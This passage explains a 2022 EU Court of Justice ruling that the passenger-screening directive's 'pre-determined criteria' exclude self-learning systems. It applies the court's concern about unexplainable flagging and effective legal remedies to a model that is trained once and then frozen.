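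The EU Court of Justice addressed machine learning in a 2022 ruling on air passenger screening. An EU directive allows authorities to compare booking data with "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that this wording excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention. It added that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. The first reason would not apply to a model that its designers train once and then leave unchanged, like the one in the benefits example, but the second would, because freezing a model does not make its results easier to explain.
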